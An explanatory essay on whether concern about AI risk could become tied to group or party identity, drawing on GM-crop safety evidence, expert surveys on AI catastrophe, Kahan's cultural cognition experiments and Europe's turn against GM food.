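# Will AI risk become an identity-coded issue, like genetically modified crops?

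## What it means for a risk to be tied to group identity

An issue is identity-coded when people's answers to a question of fact depend on the group they belong to, and others can infer that group from their answers. The group may be a political party, a church, a region or a looser cultural group. Climate change in the United States is the standard example. Whether burning fossil fuels warms the planet is a question of physics, but an American's answer is also a fair indication of how they vote.

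AI risk, meaning the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes severe harm, above all by escaping human control, could become tied to group identity. Genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists have altered by genetic engineering, are a precedent for a split between continents, because American farmers adopted them in the 1990s and most of Europe refused to grow them. But in surveys, GM food did not divide Democrats from Republicans the way climate change does. A prediction that AI risk will "go the way of GM crops" could therefore mean that continents will split over it or that parties will, and evidence for one kind of split does not support predicting the other.

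### Who disagrees with whom

A danger can divide the political parties within a country. Pew Research Center's *5 key findings on what Americans and scientists think about science* (2015) reports that 71% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans said the earth is warming mainly because of human activity, counting independents with the party they lean towards. This split was quite specific to climate change. In the same survey, 66% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats said science had mostly improved the quality of the environment, so the split did not extend to science, or even to the environment in general.

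GM crops divide countries from one another. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Genetically modified foods and human health* that roughly 70 to 80% of the world's GM farmland is in the Americas. Within the European Union, only Spain grows a GM crop commercially. Germany, France, Poland and several others used to grow them and still import them. A split between countries can leave people within each country fairly united, in which case a person's view of GM maize indicates their nationality but not how they vote.

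Some risks worry many people without setting one group against another. In the Pew survey, 57% of American adults called GM food generally unsafe to eat and 37% called it safe. Without a breakdown by group, those totals don't show whether the worry is tied to identity. The 57% could be 57% of each party, or it could be nine-tenths of one party and a quarter of the other.

### What scientists concluded about eating GM food

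The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) defines genetic engineering broadly, as any process by which people introduce or change DNA, RNA or proteins in an organism to give it a new trait or alter an old one. Only two engineered traits have spread widely on farms. One lets a crop survive a herbicide that would otherwise kill it, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. The other uses genes from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), to make the plant produce a protein that destroys the digestive cells of certain insects. In 2015 farmers grew varieties with one or both traits on about 12% of the world's planted cropland, including 83% of the land under soybeans.

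The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, asked a committee of twenty to review two decades of claims about genetically modified (GM) crops. The committee examined almost 900 publications and heard 80 speakers. It found no evidence that eating the GM foods then on sale was riskier to health than eating the conventional versions. It drew on animal feeding trials, chemical comparisons of GM and ordinary plants, and records of livestock health from before and after GM feed was introduced.

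The committee also used a natural experiment, comparing disease trends in North America and western Europe. Americans and Canadians had been eating GM food since the mid-1990s, while western Europeans mostly had not. If the food caused cancer, obesity, kidney disease or autism, the trends should have differed. It found no such difference.

The conclusion was carefully worded. Many of the animal trials were small and could have missed real effects, nobody had run long-term case-controlled studies on people, and any new food, GM or not, might have subtle benefits or harms that go undetected.

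Later work has not overturned the finding. In *Comprehensive risk assessment revealed some physiological indicators responding to various GM-crop consumption*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) pooled 58 feeding studies on maize, rice and soybeans, compared 25 bodily measures, from liver weight to blood sugar, and found a few differences. Animals on GM maize, for instance, had slightly heavier livers, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the team removed two of the studies, and no study reported diseased organs. With 25 measures and three crops, a few statistically significant results are about what chance alone would produce. A sceptic could fairly object that Monsanto, the seed company, was among the main sources of the studies.

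Kim and colleagues looked for changes in national disease rates around the time each country authorised GM products and found no consistent pattern. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the date of legal approval is a poor measure of what people ate, and national trends could hide a small effect. It does count against the large effects that many people fear.

In a 2015 Pew Research Center comparison, 88% of scientists connected with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) said GM food was generally safe, against 37% of the public. This was the widest gap among the 13 topics Pew compared. The AAAS scientists came from every discipline, so the 88% measures opinion across science rather than among toxicologists in particular. Among the public, 67% said scientists lacked a clear understanding of GM food's health effects.

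All of this concerns eating the stuff. It leaves out most of what the more thoughtful opponents of GM crops object to, and the National Academies committee took several of those objections seriously:

- Weeds in many places had evolved resistance to glyphosate, the herbicide that most GM crops tolerate. In India the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, had widely become resistant to two Bt toxins.
- Patents allowed institutions with money and lawyers to restrict what small farmers and plant breeders could use, and the price of seed could shut out poor smallholders.
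- GM traits could turn up by accident in a neighbour's organic crop, and the United States had not settled who should bear the cost.
- American yields of maize, soybeans and cotton had gone on rising, but no faster than before GM varieties arrived.

Expert bodies also disagreed about glyphosate. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic in 2015, but the European Food Safety Authority then judged a cancer risk unlikely. The committee saw no health reason to make labelling compulsory, but added that the question involves value choices that a technical assessment cannot settle.

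A voter can oppose GM crops because of patents or herbicide-resistant weeds without disputing any finding about food safety. Identity coding, as defined here, concerns beliefs about facts, so a survey measuring it needs questions such as "Is this food safe to eat?" The question "Do you support GM crops?" mixes facts with values, and groups may answer it differently only because they want different things.

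### Where experts stand on AI

Nothing like the 88% exists for AI risk. Part of the trouble is that expert surveys ask about very different things under similar names.

The broadest study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. In late 2025, 272 experts completed three rounds covering 24 risks, which ranged from false information and unemployment to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. It put the chance for dangerous capabilities at 21.5%.

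Those numbers are less startling given the definition of a catastrophe, which was, for example, either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. One very destructive hurricane can cause roughly $100 billion in losses, so an expert could give a high probability without expecting anything like a loss of human control.

In the 2023 round of its survey series, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the question. The median answer among 1,321 researchers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The typical researcher saw a small chance of such an outcome, but a minority with very high estimates pulled up the mean.

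In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue against asking researchers to put a number on extinction, because it treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how varied their concerns are. (The lead researcher on the AI Impacts survey series defends its methods in the group's *FAQ*.) O'Donovan and Gurakan's team instead asked 4,260 AI researchers an open question about what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named the problem of keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs all ranked higher.

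The 3% and the 5% hardly conflict, because the open question measures what people think of first, while the probability question measures how likely they think one particular outcome is. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about fake news, which is already here. The open survey also had a response rate of only 7.6%, and its answers date from June and July 2024, which is a long time ago in AI.

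Opinion may well have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. That majority includes both people who want a somewhat slower pace and people who want a halt, and the result concerns policy, so it doesn't give a probability of disaster. Still, it would be surprising if the field regarded the danger as fringe.

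Some of the loudest warnings about AI now come from people who built the technology or work at the companies selling it. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, who saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The same week, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who warned that a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act".

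This is nearly the reverse of what happened with GM crops. Most scientists told a worried public that GM food was safe to eat, and it would have been very odd for a seed company's head of strategy to warn that the maize might get out of control.

The reversal is only partial, however. AI researchers in the 2024 survey were much more positive about AI overall than the public was, much as scientists were about GM food. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 28% of the British public in an official 2023 survey. Researchers and the public most often picked the same three harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Alarm within the field is mostly about where the most advanced systems are heading.

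Siding with the experts means different things on different issues. On climate change, it means worrying more than many Republicans do, while on GM food it means worrying less than most of the public. On AI, a person or a political party can find eminent researchers who support almost any level of concern.

### How to tell whether an issue has become identity-coded

If a risk is tied to group identity, the gap between the parties' views of it should be large, it should be wider among people who follow the subject and understand science, and it should follow party leaders' positions over time.

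**Size of the gap.** The party gap is the share of Democrats who give an answer minus the share of Republicans who give the same answer. In Pew's 2015 figures on the human causes of climate change, those shares were 71% and 27%, a gap of 44 percentage points. The gap may have changed since then, but the 2015 figure gives a sense of how far apart the parties can be on a thoroughly partisan risk.

Both shares come from samples, so any gap is partly luck. Its standard error, which is the typical distance between the gap in a poll and the gap in the whole population, is

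SE = √( *d* × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ] )

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of Democrats and Republicans in the poll, and the shares are written as fractions, so 71% is 0.71. Each term in the square brackets is the sampling variance of one party's share. It is largest when a party is evenly divided, and it shrinks as the pollster interviews more people. The terms add because the two groups are separate.

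The remaining symbol, *d*, is the design effect. Pollsters weight the answers so that the sample matches the population in age, education and so on, which makes the results noisier, and *d* measures how much. A simple random sample has *d* = 1. If *d* = 1.5, 900 interviews carry only as much information as 600 from a simple random sample.

In a poll of 450 Democrats and 450 Republicans with a design effect of 1.5, the standard error of the gap between the two parties' climate shares is 3.7 points. The usual 95% range extends two standard errors either side, so a measured gap of 44 points would suggest a true gap between about 37 and 51. A measured gap of 5 points in the same poll would have a margin of about 8, so it could not be distinguished from no gap at all.

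ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that Democrats and Republicans hold "in roughly equal measure" that the government has done too little to regulate AI, but the shares it gives for a poll from early 2026 are 77% and 53%. That 24-point gap is far too large to be due to chance in a sample like the one above. But Democrats tend to favor regulation more in general, so the gap should not be compared directly with the partisan gap in beliefs about what is warming the planet.

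The formula accounts only for random sampling error, but the wording of a question also affects the results. When Pew Research Center asked half its sample simply whether there was solid evidence that the earth is warming, 87% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said yes, a gap of 34 points instead of 44.

A large gap between Democrats and Republicans in how they see a danger could have causes other than group identity. They differ in age, occupation and where they live, and any of these might affect their views. One side may also not have heard the evidence, in which case the gap should narrow among people who know more.

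Concern about climate change rises with science literacy among liberals and falls among conservatives, so the gap between the two groups widens. Dan Kahan of Yale University described this result at a workshop summarised in the National Research Council's *Public Engagement on Genetically Modified Organisms* (2015). In Kahan's words, people who reason more like scientists become "better indicators of what people like them think about this issue". Experiments on group loyalty offer one explanation, but the pattern alone does not prove it, because well-informed people may just be better at working out which claims fit the values they already hold.

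Experts disagree about AI, so nobody can say in advance whether a knowledgeable person should be more or less worried about it. It would be a sign of identity coding if knowledgeable Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about the risk than uninformed ones do.

One ordinary poll is rarely large enough to show whether the party gap differs between better-informed and worse-informed people. If a sample of 900, half from each party, is divided into a better-informed half and a worse-informed half, each half has only 225 people from each party. When opinion is fairly evenly divided, the party gap in one half has to exceed the gap in the other by about 16 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

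An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure about which position a group's members should take. If such cues drive a gap between groups' views of a risk, the gap should open or widen after leaders take opposite sides, and soonest among people who follow politics, because they hear the cues first. Climate change became partisan over several years, as party leaders moved apart on it.

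The order of events matters because politicians also follow voters. If leaders and the public divide along party lines at the same time, a chart of their views can't show which group followed the other. Testing this requires repeated polls with the same wording, from before and after the leaders moved. Small changes between polls may be noise, since comparing two party gaps combines the errors in both. Between two polls the size of the imaginary one, the gap would have to change by about 11 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

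## How group loyalty changes what people believe about a risk

Dan Kahan attributes the divisions over climate change and some other dangers to cultural cognition, people's tendency to form beliefs about a danger that fit their group's values. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, he presents this as one of several ways to test Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky's older theory that people's fears reflect the kind of society they want. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on nanotechnology, a new vaccine and the Zika virus, conducted when many Americans had not yet formed a firm opinion about them.

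### Two scales of values

Kahan's group places each person on two scales. The first runs from hierarchical to egalitarian. Hierarchical people are comfortable with differences of rank and with separate roles for men and women, while egalitarians want such differences to matter little. The second runs from individualist to communitarian. Individualists think people should look after themselves without interference, while communitarians think society should look after its members, even if that limits their choices.

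The scores come from a questionnaire in which people mark how far they agree with a series of statements. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) used 12 statements for the first scale and 18 for the second. One statement was that many of society's problems come from the decline of the family in which the man works and the woman stays home. Researchers still use shorter versions. *Cultural Worldview and Rural Consumer Preferences for Genetically Modified Foods* (2025) used one in a survey of 932 American grocery shoppers and found that individualists were more accepting of poultry labelled as GM.

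Under the theory, hierarchical individualists are sceptical of most environmental and technological risks. If a factory's fumes are dangerous, the government has a reason to restrict business, which individualists dislike, and the people who run industry look bad, which bothers those who respect rank. Egalitarian communitarians already suspect commerce of causing inequality and rewarding selfishness, so they find it easy to believe that it also endangers people. Hierarchical individualists tend to worry more than egalitarian communitarians about immigration, so neither group is more fearful of every risk.

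Worldview is not quite the same as party. In a 2014 post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan argued that his worldview scales and ordinary left–right questions measure the same underlying loyalties, and that his scales usually measure them better. He may be right, but people with different worldviews can disagree even when Democrats and Republicans don't, as happened in some of his experiments.

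### Why it can pay to agree with your group

According to the theory, people's feelings about things like guns or factories come partly from their group. Those feelings affect what they believe about the facts, because people find it uncomfortable to think that something they admire is harmful or that something they find disgusting is safe.

Someone who disagrees with friends and relatives on a charged issue may look like a bad person to them, and may lose their company or help. But being wrong about the facts often does that person no harm, because one voter's opinion about climate change, for example, has almost no effect on the climate.

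A simple inequality makes the trade-off clear. Let *q* be the chance that your own belief changes what society does, *B* what a better policy would be worth to you, and *S* what you would lose by falling out with your group. Agreeing with the group pays whenever

*S* > *q* × *B*

If *q* is one in ten million and *B* is $100,000, the right-hand side is one cent, and almost any friendship is worth more than that. Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017), in *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, call the resulting behaviour "individually rational, if collectively disastrous", since a society can misjudge the danger even when each member acts sensibly.

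Kahan argues that people who live with these incentives develop habits of mind that protect their standing. They look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence and accept welcome evidence more easily, a pattern called identity-protective cognition. It is largely unconscious, so people who do it are sincere.

The inequality fits climate change better than it fits vaccines. A parent's decision about whether to vaccinate a daughter strongly affects what happens to her, so *q* is close to 1 and a mistake could be very harmful. If group loyalty distorts beliefs even there, it must be because people carry the habit of believing what their group believes into decisions where it no longer benefits them.

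### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Early polls found that the few Americans who knew about it mostly liked it, and some researchers expected everyone else to come to like it as they learned more. Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this prediction on 1,862 Americans in December 2006 (*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, 2008).

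About 1,500 participants read only a short neutral definition, and more than 80% of them had previously heard little or nothing about the subject. The other participants, about 350, also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as cheaper energy and better treatments, and another on possible harms, such as particles that are dangerous to breathe. Everyone then answered on a four-point scale, where a higher score meant the benefits outweighed the risks.

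| Group | Definition only | With balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |

The information barely changed the average, but it moved the two worldview groups in opposite directions. Egalitarian communitarians went from slightly keener than hierarchical individualists to 0.24 points less keen. That gap is modest on a four-point scale, and the team used one-tailed tests, which check only for a difference in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. The gap between Republicans and Democrats was half the size and too small to distinguish from chance.

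Among people who already knew about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But they were also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and pornography, which knowing about nanotechnology would not explain. Kahan's team concluded that individualists were more likely both to read about new technology and to approve of it.

### The HPV vaccine

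Human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sex and causes cervical cancer. By 2007, American states were arguing over whether to require schoolgirls to get a new vaccine against it. That year, Kahan and Braman's team asked 1,538 adults about the vaccine's dangers and benefits, including whether it would encourage girls to have sex.

Among people who read no arguments, hierarchical individualists rated the vaccine only 0.16 points riskier than egalitarian communitarians did on a four-point scale. The gap was 0.57 points among people who had first read two arguments from unnamed experts, one for compulsory vaccination and one against. The arguments made both groups more worried, but had a much larger effect on hierarchical individualists. This result depends on combining the hierarchy and individualism scales, since neither alone had a statistically significant effect on how people responded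 to the arguments.

The remaining 1,032 people read the same arguments next to a photograph of each fictional expert and a list of his books. All four experts were white men. One had written *The War on American Manhood*, and another *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. The study randomly assigned which man argued which side.

The team treated the two scales as the axes of a map and measured how far each participant stood from each expert. A participant's affinity with the vaccine's critic was

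*A* = √[(*h* − *h*ₚ)² + (*i* − *i*ₚ)²] − √[(*h* − *h*꜀)² + (*i* − *i*꜀)²]

Here *h* and *i* are the participant's scores on the hierarchy and individualism scales, and the subscripts *p* and *c* mark the supporter of vaccination and the critic. The first square root is the participant's distance from the supporter and the second is their distance from the critic, so *A* is larger for people whose values are closer to the critic's. Each extra point of *A* raised perceived risk by 0.19 points, with the participant's own values held constant.

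The team used this equation to estimate how the gap would change with the speakers. When each group heard its own kind of expert argue the side it already leaned towards, the gap was 0.83. When the experts swapped sides, it fell to 0.16, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When both experts were equally close to a participant's values, it was 0.50. The speaker therefore mattered a good deal to the division between the groups, but the whole equation accounted for only 7% of the variation in how worried individual people were.

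This trick is hard to use in real politics. In 2007 Rick Perry, the conservative Republican governor of Texas, ordered vaccination for schoolgirls, and observers thought conservative resistance might soften. Then news came out that Merck, the vaccine's manufacturer, had given money to Perry's re-election campaign. The state legislature overturned the order.

### The Zika virus

Americans already disagreed about the HPV vaccine when Kahan's team studied it. For a 2017 paper, Kahan and Jamieson's team chose Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects, because it had not yet divided people. In the spring of 2016, the team had 2,400 American adults each read one of three news stories, all with the same medical facts and official advice. One had a plain public-health headline. Another opened with an environmental group's warning that global warming could spread the virus, and the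 third opened with an anti-immigration group's warning that illegal immigrants could spread it.

The researchers combined the answers to two questions about worry into one score and measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. Even with the plain health story, egalitarian communitarians were 0.45 standard deviations more worried than hierarchical individualists. With the climate story, the gap was 0.75, entirely because hierarchical individualists worried less. This increase is only just larger than its margin of error.

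The immigration story had a clearer effect. Hierarchical individualists who read it were 0.65 standard deviations more worried than those who read the climate story, and egalitarian communitarians were 0.31 less worried, which made hierarchical individualists the more worried group. But by subtraction, the new gap was only about 0.2, smaller than the gap among readers of the plain health story. So the experiment is good evidence that a political association can change which side worries more about a disease, and weaker evidence that it can create a division where none existed.

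The news story also had no effect on which policies people supported. Most participants favoured strong action against Zika from the start, which left little room for change. Kahan and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure might have an effect, but they had no data on it. The results also disappeared when they sorted people by left–right politics instead of worldview, which makes it hard to use this experiment to predict a split between parties.

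### Why knowing more science can widen the gap

The climate pattern that Kahan described at the National Research Council workshop, in which scientific literacy goes with more concern among liberals and less among conservatives, has a simple mathematical form. Let *s* be a person's science score, and let *L* be 1 for a liberal and −1 for a conservative. Then

concern = *a* + *bL* + *cs* + *d*(*L* × *s*)

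In Kahan's data, the people with the highest science literacy scores are on average no more concerned than those with the lowest. But the gap in concern between liberals and conservatives with the same score grows as the score rises. Surveys show similar patterns for nuclear power, fracking and private gun ownership.

Kahan thinks scientific skill makes people better at defending their group's position, because they can more easily find flaws in studies that contradict it and excuse flaws in studies that support it. The Zika experiment gave this some support. When fear of the virus suited their group, participants with average science scores were 4 percentage points more likely to wrongly believe that Europe had a Zika outbreak. The difference was 27 points for participants who scored one standard deviation above average.

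The same people were also more likely to believe that anyone with Zika soon has noticeable symptoms. This mistaken belief is reassuring, and it could lead a couple to skip precautions before a pregnancy, even though people without symptoms can pass the virus on through sex. The belief could therefore hurt the person who held it, which suggests that the habit of siding with one's group sometimes carries over into private decisions.

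People don't have to distrust science for this to happen. In another study Kahan described at the workshop, participants read profiles of scientists who each took a high-risk or low-risk position on a subject such as climate change. Participants tended to regard a scientist as an expert when the scientist's position suited their own outlook, and none of them thought they disagreed with the scientific consensus.

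Still, scientific knowledge was not randomly assigned, and Americans who know a lot of science may also follow politics more closely.

### Loyalty, or just different sources?

James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, argue that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning could also come from people who only want the truth but trust different sources.

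Suppose Ann and Ben both start out thinking that a vaccine is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and then hear two experts disagree. Ann believes that the expert who calls it dangerous is right 80% of the time, and that the other is right 60% of the time. Ben believes the reverse. If the experts make their mistakes independently, Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives Ann's odds of danger as

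(0.8 / 0.2) ÷ (0.6 / 0.4) = 4 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 2.7

This is a probability of about 73%, compared with 27% for Ben. They finished 46 points apart even though they heard the same debate and neither was trying to please anybody.

This could explain most of the result with the invented HPV experts. It explains the nanotechnology result less well because the information had no named source, although someone who thinks companies usually hide dangers could reasonably give more weight to the paragraph on risks. In the Zika experiment, the stories gave identical medical facts but quoted different campaigners. If people decide whom to trust based on who belongs to their side, though, loyalty still partly explains what they believe, but it acts earlier, when they choose whom to trust.

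In an experiment on what they called motivated numeracy, Kahan and several colleagues gave participants a small table of results that they could check for themselves and asked what it showed. The raw counts suggested the wrong answer, and participants had to compare proportions to find the right one. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers usually did better than others. When the same numbers were about gun control, these people did much better if the correct answer suited their politics than if it didn't. They seemed to do the extra arithmetic only when the obvious answer conflicted with their politics.

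Later replications have given this finding less support. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, found at most weak support for the idea that numerate people are the most biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) reported no such pattern in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*.

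Another rival explanation, which many political scientists accept, is that people save effort by copying whoever seems to be on their side, as they may do in experiments that reveal a party's position on a policy. On that view, the division over Zika would reflect mental laziness. Kahan and colleagues reply that laziness should affect the most capable thinkers least, but in their data the distortion was strongest among those thinkers. They admit that this argument isn't decisive, and it looks weaker now that larger studies of numeracy have failed to find the same pattern.

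The climate surveys are more reliable because they describe who believes what, without having to explain why. The experiments also give decent evidence that people with different values can draw different conclusions from the same information. It is much less certain whether they do so to stay loyal to their group or because they trust different people. The weakest part of the theory is the claim that clever people are the most likely to let group loyalty shape their beliefs.

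### Why most new risks divide nobody

Very few dangers split the public, though nearly all would if people always believed what suited their group. Americans don't divide over medical X-rays or the magnetic fields around power lines, for example. Kahan and colleagues accept that without something more, their theory was "in danger of explaining everything and hence nothing".

Kahan's team argues that relying on your group usually works. Nobody can check all the science they depend on, so people learn from those around them which experts to believe. A group that regularly misled its members about their health wouldn't last long. Different groups therefore tend to reach the same answer, until something turns a view about the danger into a sign of which side a person is on. The team blames what it calls culturally antagonistic memes, which are catchy, contemptuous arguments that link a position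 on a risk to a group the speaker despises.

Their favourite example is a comparison of the HPV and hepatitis B vaccines. Both protect against a sexually transmitted virus that causes cancer, and American health authorities recommended both for every child of the relevant age, though at first they recommended the HPV vaccine only for girls. State health agencies added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements with little fuss. Most parents heard about it from their child's doctor, and well over 90% of children received it.

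The HPV vaccine's introduction went differently, and Kahan and Landrum (2017) blame much of this on decisions by its manufacturer, Merck. The company wanted to establish itself before a competitor arrived, so it sought fast-track approval for a girls-only vaccine and campaigned for state legislatures to make it compulsory. Parents heard about the vaccine through political news, where liberal commentators called Republicans morons and a conservative commentator complained about using teenage girls as lab rats. Dozens of states rejected the requirement.

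The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood, so its vaccine was never as closely associated with teenage sex. That might have protected the vaccine from controversy even if Merck had been selling it.

Insults can give a risk a group meaning, but so can the use people have in mind for a technology. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes an experiment that showed this. When the researchers emphasised consumer goods, individualists saw more benefit in nanotechnology and egalitarians saw more risk. When they emphasised monitoring pollution, the pattern reversed. A new technology with many uses could therefore face opposition from different groups depending on which use becomes best known.

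Kahan and Rejeski also warned that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and GM organisms, although they added that conflict was not inevitable. Eight years later, Kahan's Zika paper reported that no sizeable group of Americans was angry about nanotechnology in consumer products. GM food was also a poor precedent, because Kahan's own surveys had by then found no meaningful partisan or cultural division over it among ordinary Americans.

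A risk can divide people in a laboratory experiment without ever dividing the public. Kahan's theory predicts a split over a danger as new as loss of control over AI only if people come to treat worry about it, or lack of worry, as the mark of a group they dislike. Researchers would have to track insults in the debate before a split appeared to test this properly, because almost any long public argument produces a few that someone could blame afterwards.

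## How Europeans turned against genetically modified crops

In the mid-1980s most Europeans barely knew what genetic modification was, and until 1990 their governments had almost no rules about it. Some environmental groups and the German Greens were already campaigning against it, with little success. By the end of 1999 the big supermarket chains were dropping GM ingredients and the European Union had stopped approving new GM products. No GM health disaster had occurred in the meantime, so the change must have had another cause.

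### Mad cows, soybeans and a sheep

In March 1996 the British government announced that mad cow disease (bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or BSE) had probably spread to people who ate beef. Ministers had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe. Later that year American GM soybeans began arriving in European ports, mixed with ordinary beans and unlabelled. In February 1997 Scottish scientists presented Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell.

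Only the soybeans involved GM food. BSE spread through feed made from dead cattle, and Dolly was a cloned sheep not meant for food. But all three were trigger events, meaning events that quickly change how the public sees a risk, whether or not they are logically relevant to it.

BSE gave people a reason to doubt official reassurance about food in general. In 1996, a north London woman said of GM organisms, "The minute they tell you not to worry about something, you worry" (quoted in Mohorčich 2018, *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us about the Adoption*).

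Dolly, the cloned sheep, made biotechnology frightening in a different way. The social psychologist George Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, describes how newspapers across Europe printed the same three or four photographs with much the same commentary. One British headline presented the cloning as a proud world first. Within a day the papers were writing about "Hitler's dream", and within three days about eugenics and designer babies. Gaskell suspects that such coverage leaves people with images they draw on later when they form a view of something like GM food, though he doesn't think they simply absorb what they read.

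The amount of coverage may also have mattered. In earlier work that Mohorčich summarises, Gaskell compared twelve European newspapers with the *Washington Post* from 1984 to 1996. Coverage of GM food grew faster in Europe, and opinion then soured more there than in the United States, although the European papers were not consistently more negative. Gaskell suggested that in a technological controversy, more coverage of any kind makes people warier, perhaps because they take the existence of an argument as a sign that something is wrong. The evidence is thin, because the study used one newspaper to represent the whole American press and stopped before the news of Dolly the cloned sheep, when the tone of coverage plainly did change.

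### How far opinion moved

The European Commission's Eurobarometer opinion surveys covered biotechnology in 1996 and again in November 1999, when interviewers spoke to 16,082 people in the fifteen countries then in the EU. Interviewers asked separately whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging.

There are sixteen ways to answer four yes-or-no questions about GM food, but Gaskell found that only three were common. Supporters thought GM food was useful, safe, acceptable and worth encouraging. "Risk tolerant" supporters agreed, except that they thought it was risky. Opponents thought it was risky and didn't think it was useful, acceptable or worth encouraging.

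The table shows opponents as a percentage of people who fitted one of these three patterns. The 1999 figures are from Gaskell and the 1996 figures are from Mohorčich.

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51 | 81 | +30 |
| Luxembourg | 44 | 70 | +26 |
| Belgium | 28 | 53 | +25 |
| Britain | 33 | 53 | +20 |
| France | 46 | 65 | +19 |
| Ireland | 27 | 44 | +17 |
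| Portugal | 28 | 45 | +17 |
| Italy | 39 | 51 | +12 |
| Spain | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Denmark | 57 | 65 | +8 |
| Finland | 23 | 31 | +8 |
| Germany | 44 | 51 | +7 |
| Netherlands | 22 | 25 | +3 |
| Austria | 69 | 70 | +1 |
| Sweden | 58 | 59 | +1 |

Some accounts give Britain's 1999 figure as 51%, but Gaskell's own table has 53%. The most dramatic row in the table is Greece's, but its three percentages add up to only 95, so it may contain a misprint.

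Measured opposition rose in every country, by about 14 points on average. Each national sample was roughly 1,000 people, and perhaps half of them fitted one of the three patterns, so a change of less than 6 to 8 points could easily be chance. Opposition probably didn't change in Austria and Sweden, where people were already hostile in 1996, before most of the protests and the news of Dolly, the cloned sheep.

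These figures also make it harder to attribute the whole shift to mad cow disease (BSE). The 1996 survey took place in October and November, more than six months after the British announcement, so the first column already includes any immediate shock. Opinion afterwards shifted more in Greece, Luxembourg and Belgium than in Britain, the centre of the crisis. BSE could still have had a delayed effect by making people more willing to believe the next food scare.

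A bigger problem is that the figures leave out many people. Gaskell calls those who fitted a pattern the "decided public" and excludes everyone with mixed or missing answers. Across the EU, opponents rose from 39% to 53% of the decided public, but only from 20% to 24% of everyone interviewed.

Both pairs of numbers are correct. If *O* is the share of all respondents who were opponents and *S* is the share who were supporters of either kind, the headline figure is

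*O* / (*O* + *S*)

In 1996, opponents made up 20 / (20 + 32), or about 38%, of supporters and opponents combined (the published 39% comes from unrounded data). In 1999 they made up 24 / (24 + 21), or 53%. If support had stayed at 32%, the increase in opponents would have raised the figure only to 43%, so most of the swing came from the fall in support. Over the same period, the share with mixed or missing answers grew from 48% to 55%. Many Europeans seem to have withdrawn their approval without becoming opponents, which is a milder change than the country table suggests.

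### From protest to a halt in approvals

Environmental groups such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth led the campaign, and consumer groups, farmers and churches joined it. Their reasons differed, and shoppers could object to unlabelled soya without having any view on how pollen might affect wild plants. Gaskell's surveys found that in 1999 Europeans were about neutral on GM crops but clearly against GM food. He concluded that food safety and the lack of choice worried the public more than the environmental dangers that some activists stressed.

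The protests were mostly small, but they made good pictures. Activists blocked ships, dug up test fields and took their clothes off at the World Food Summit. They also had political allies, since Green parties were entering national governments and some Christian Democrats were sympathetic.

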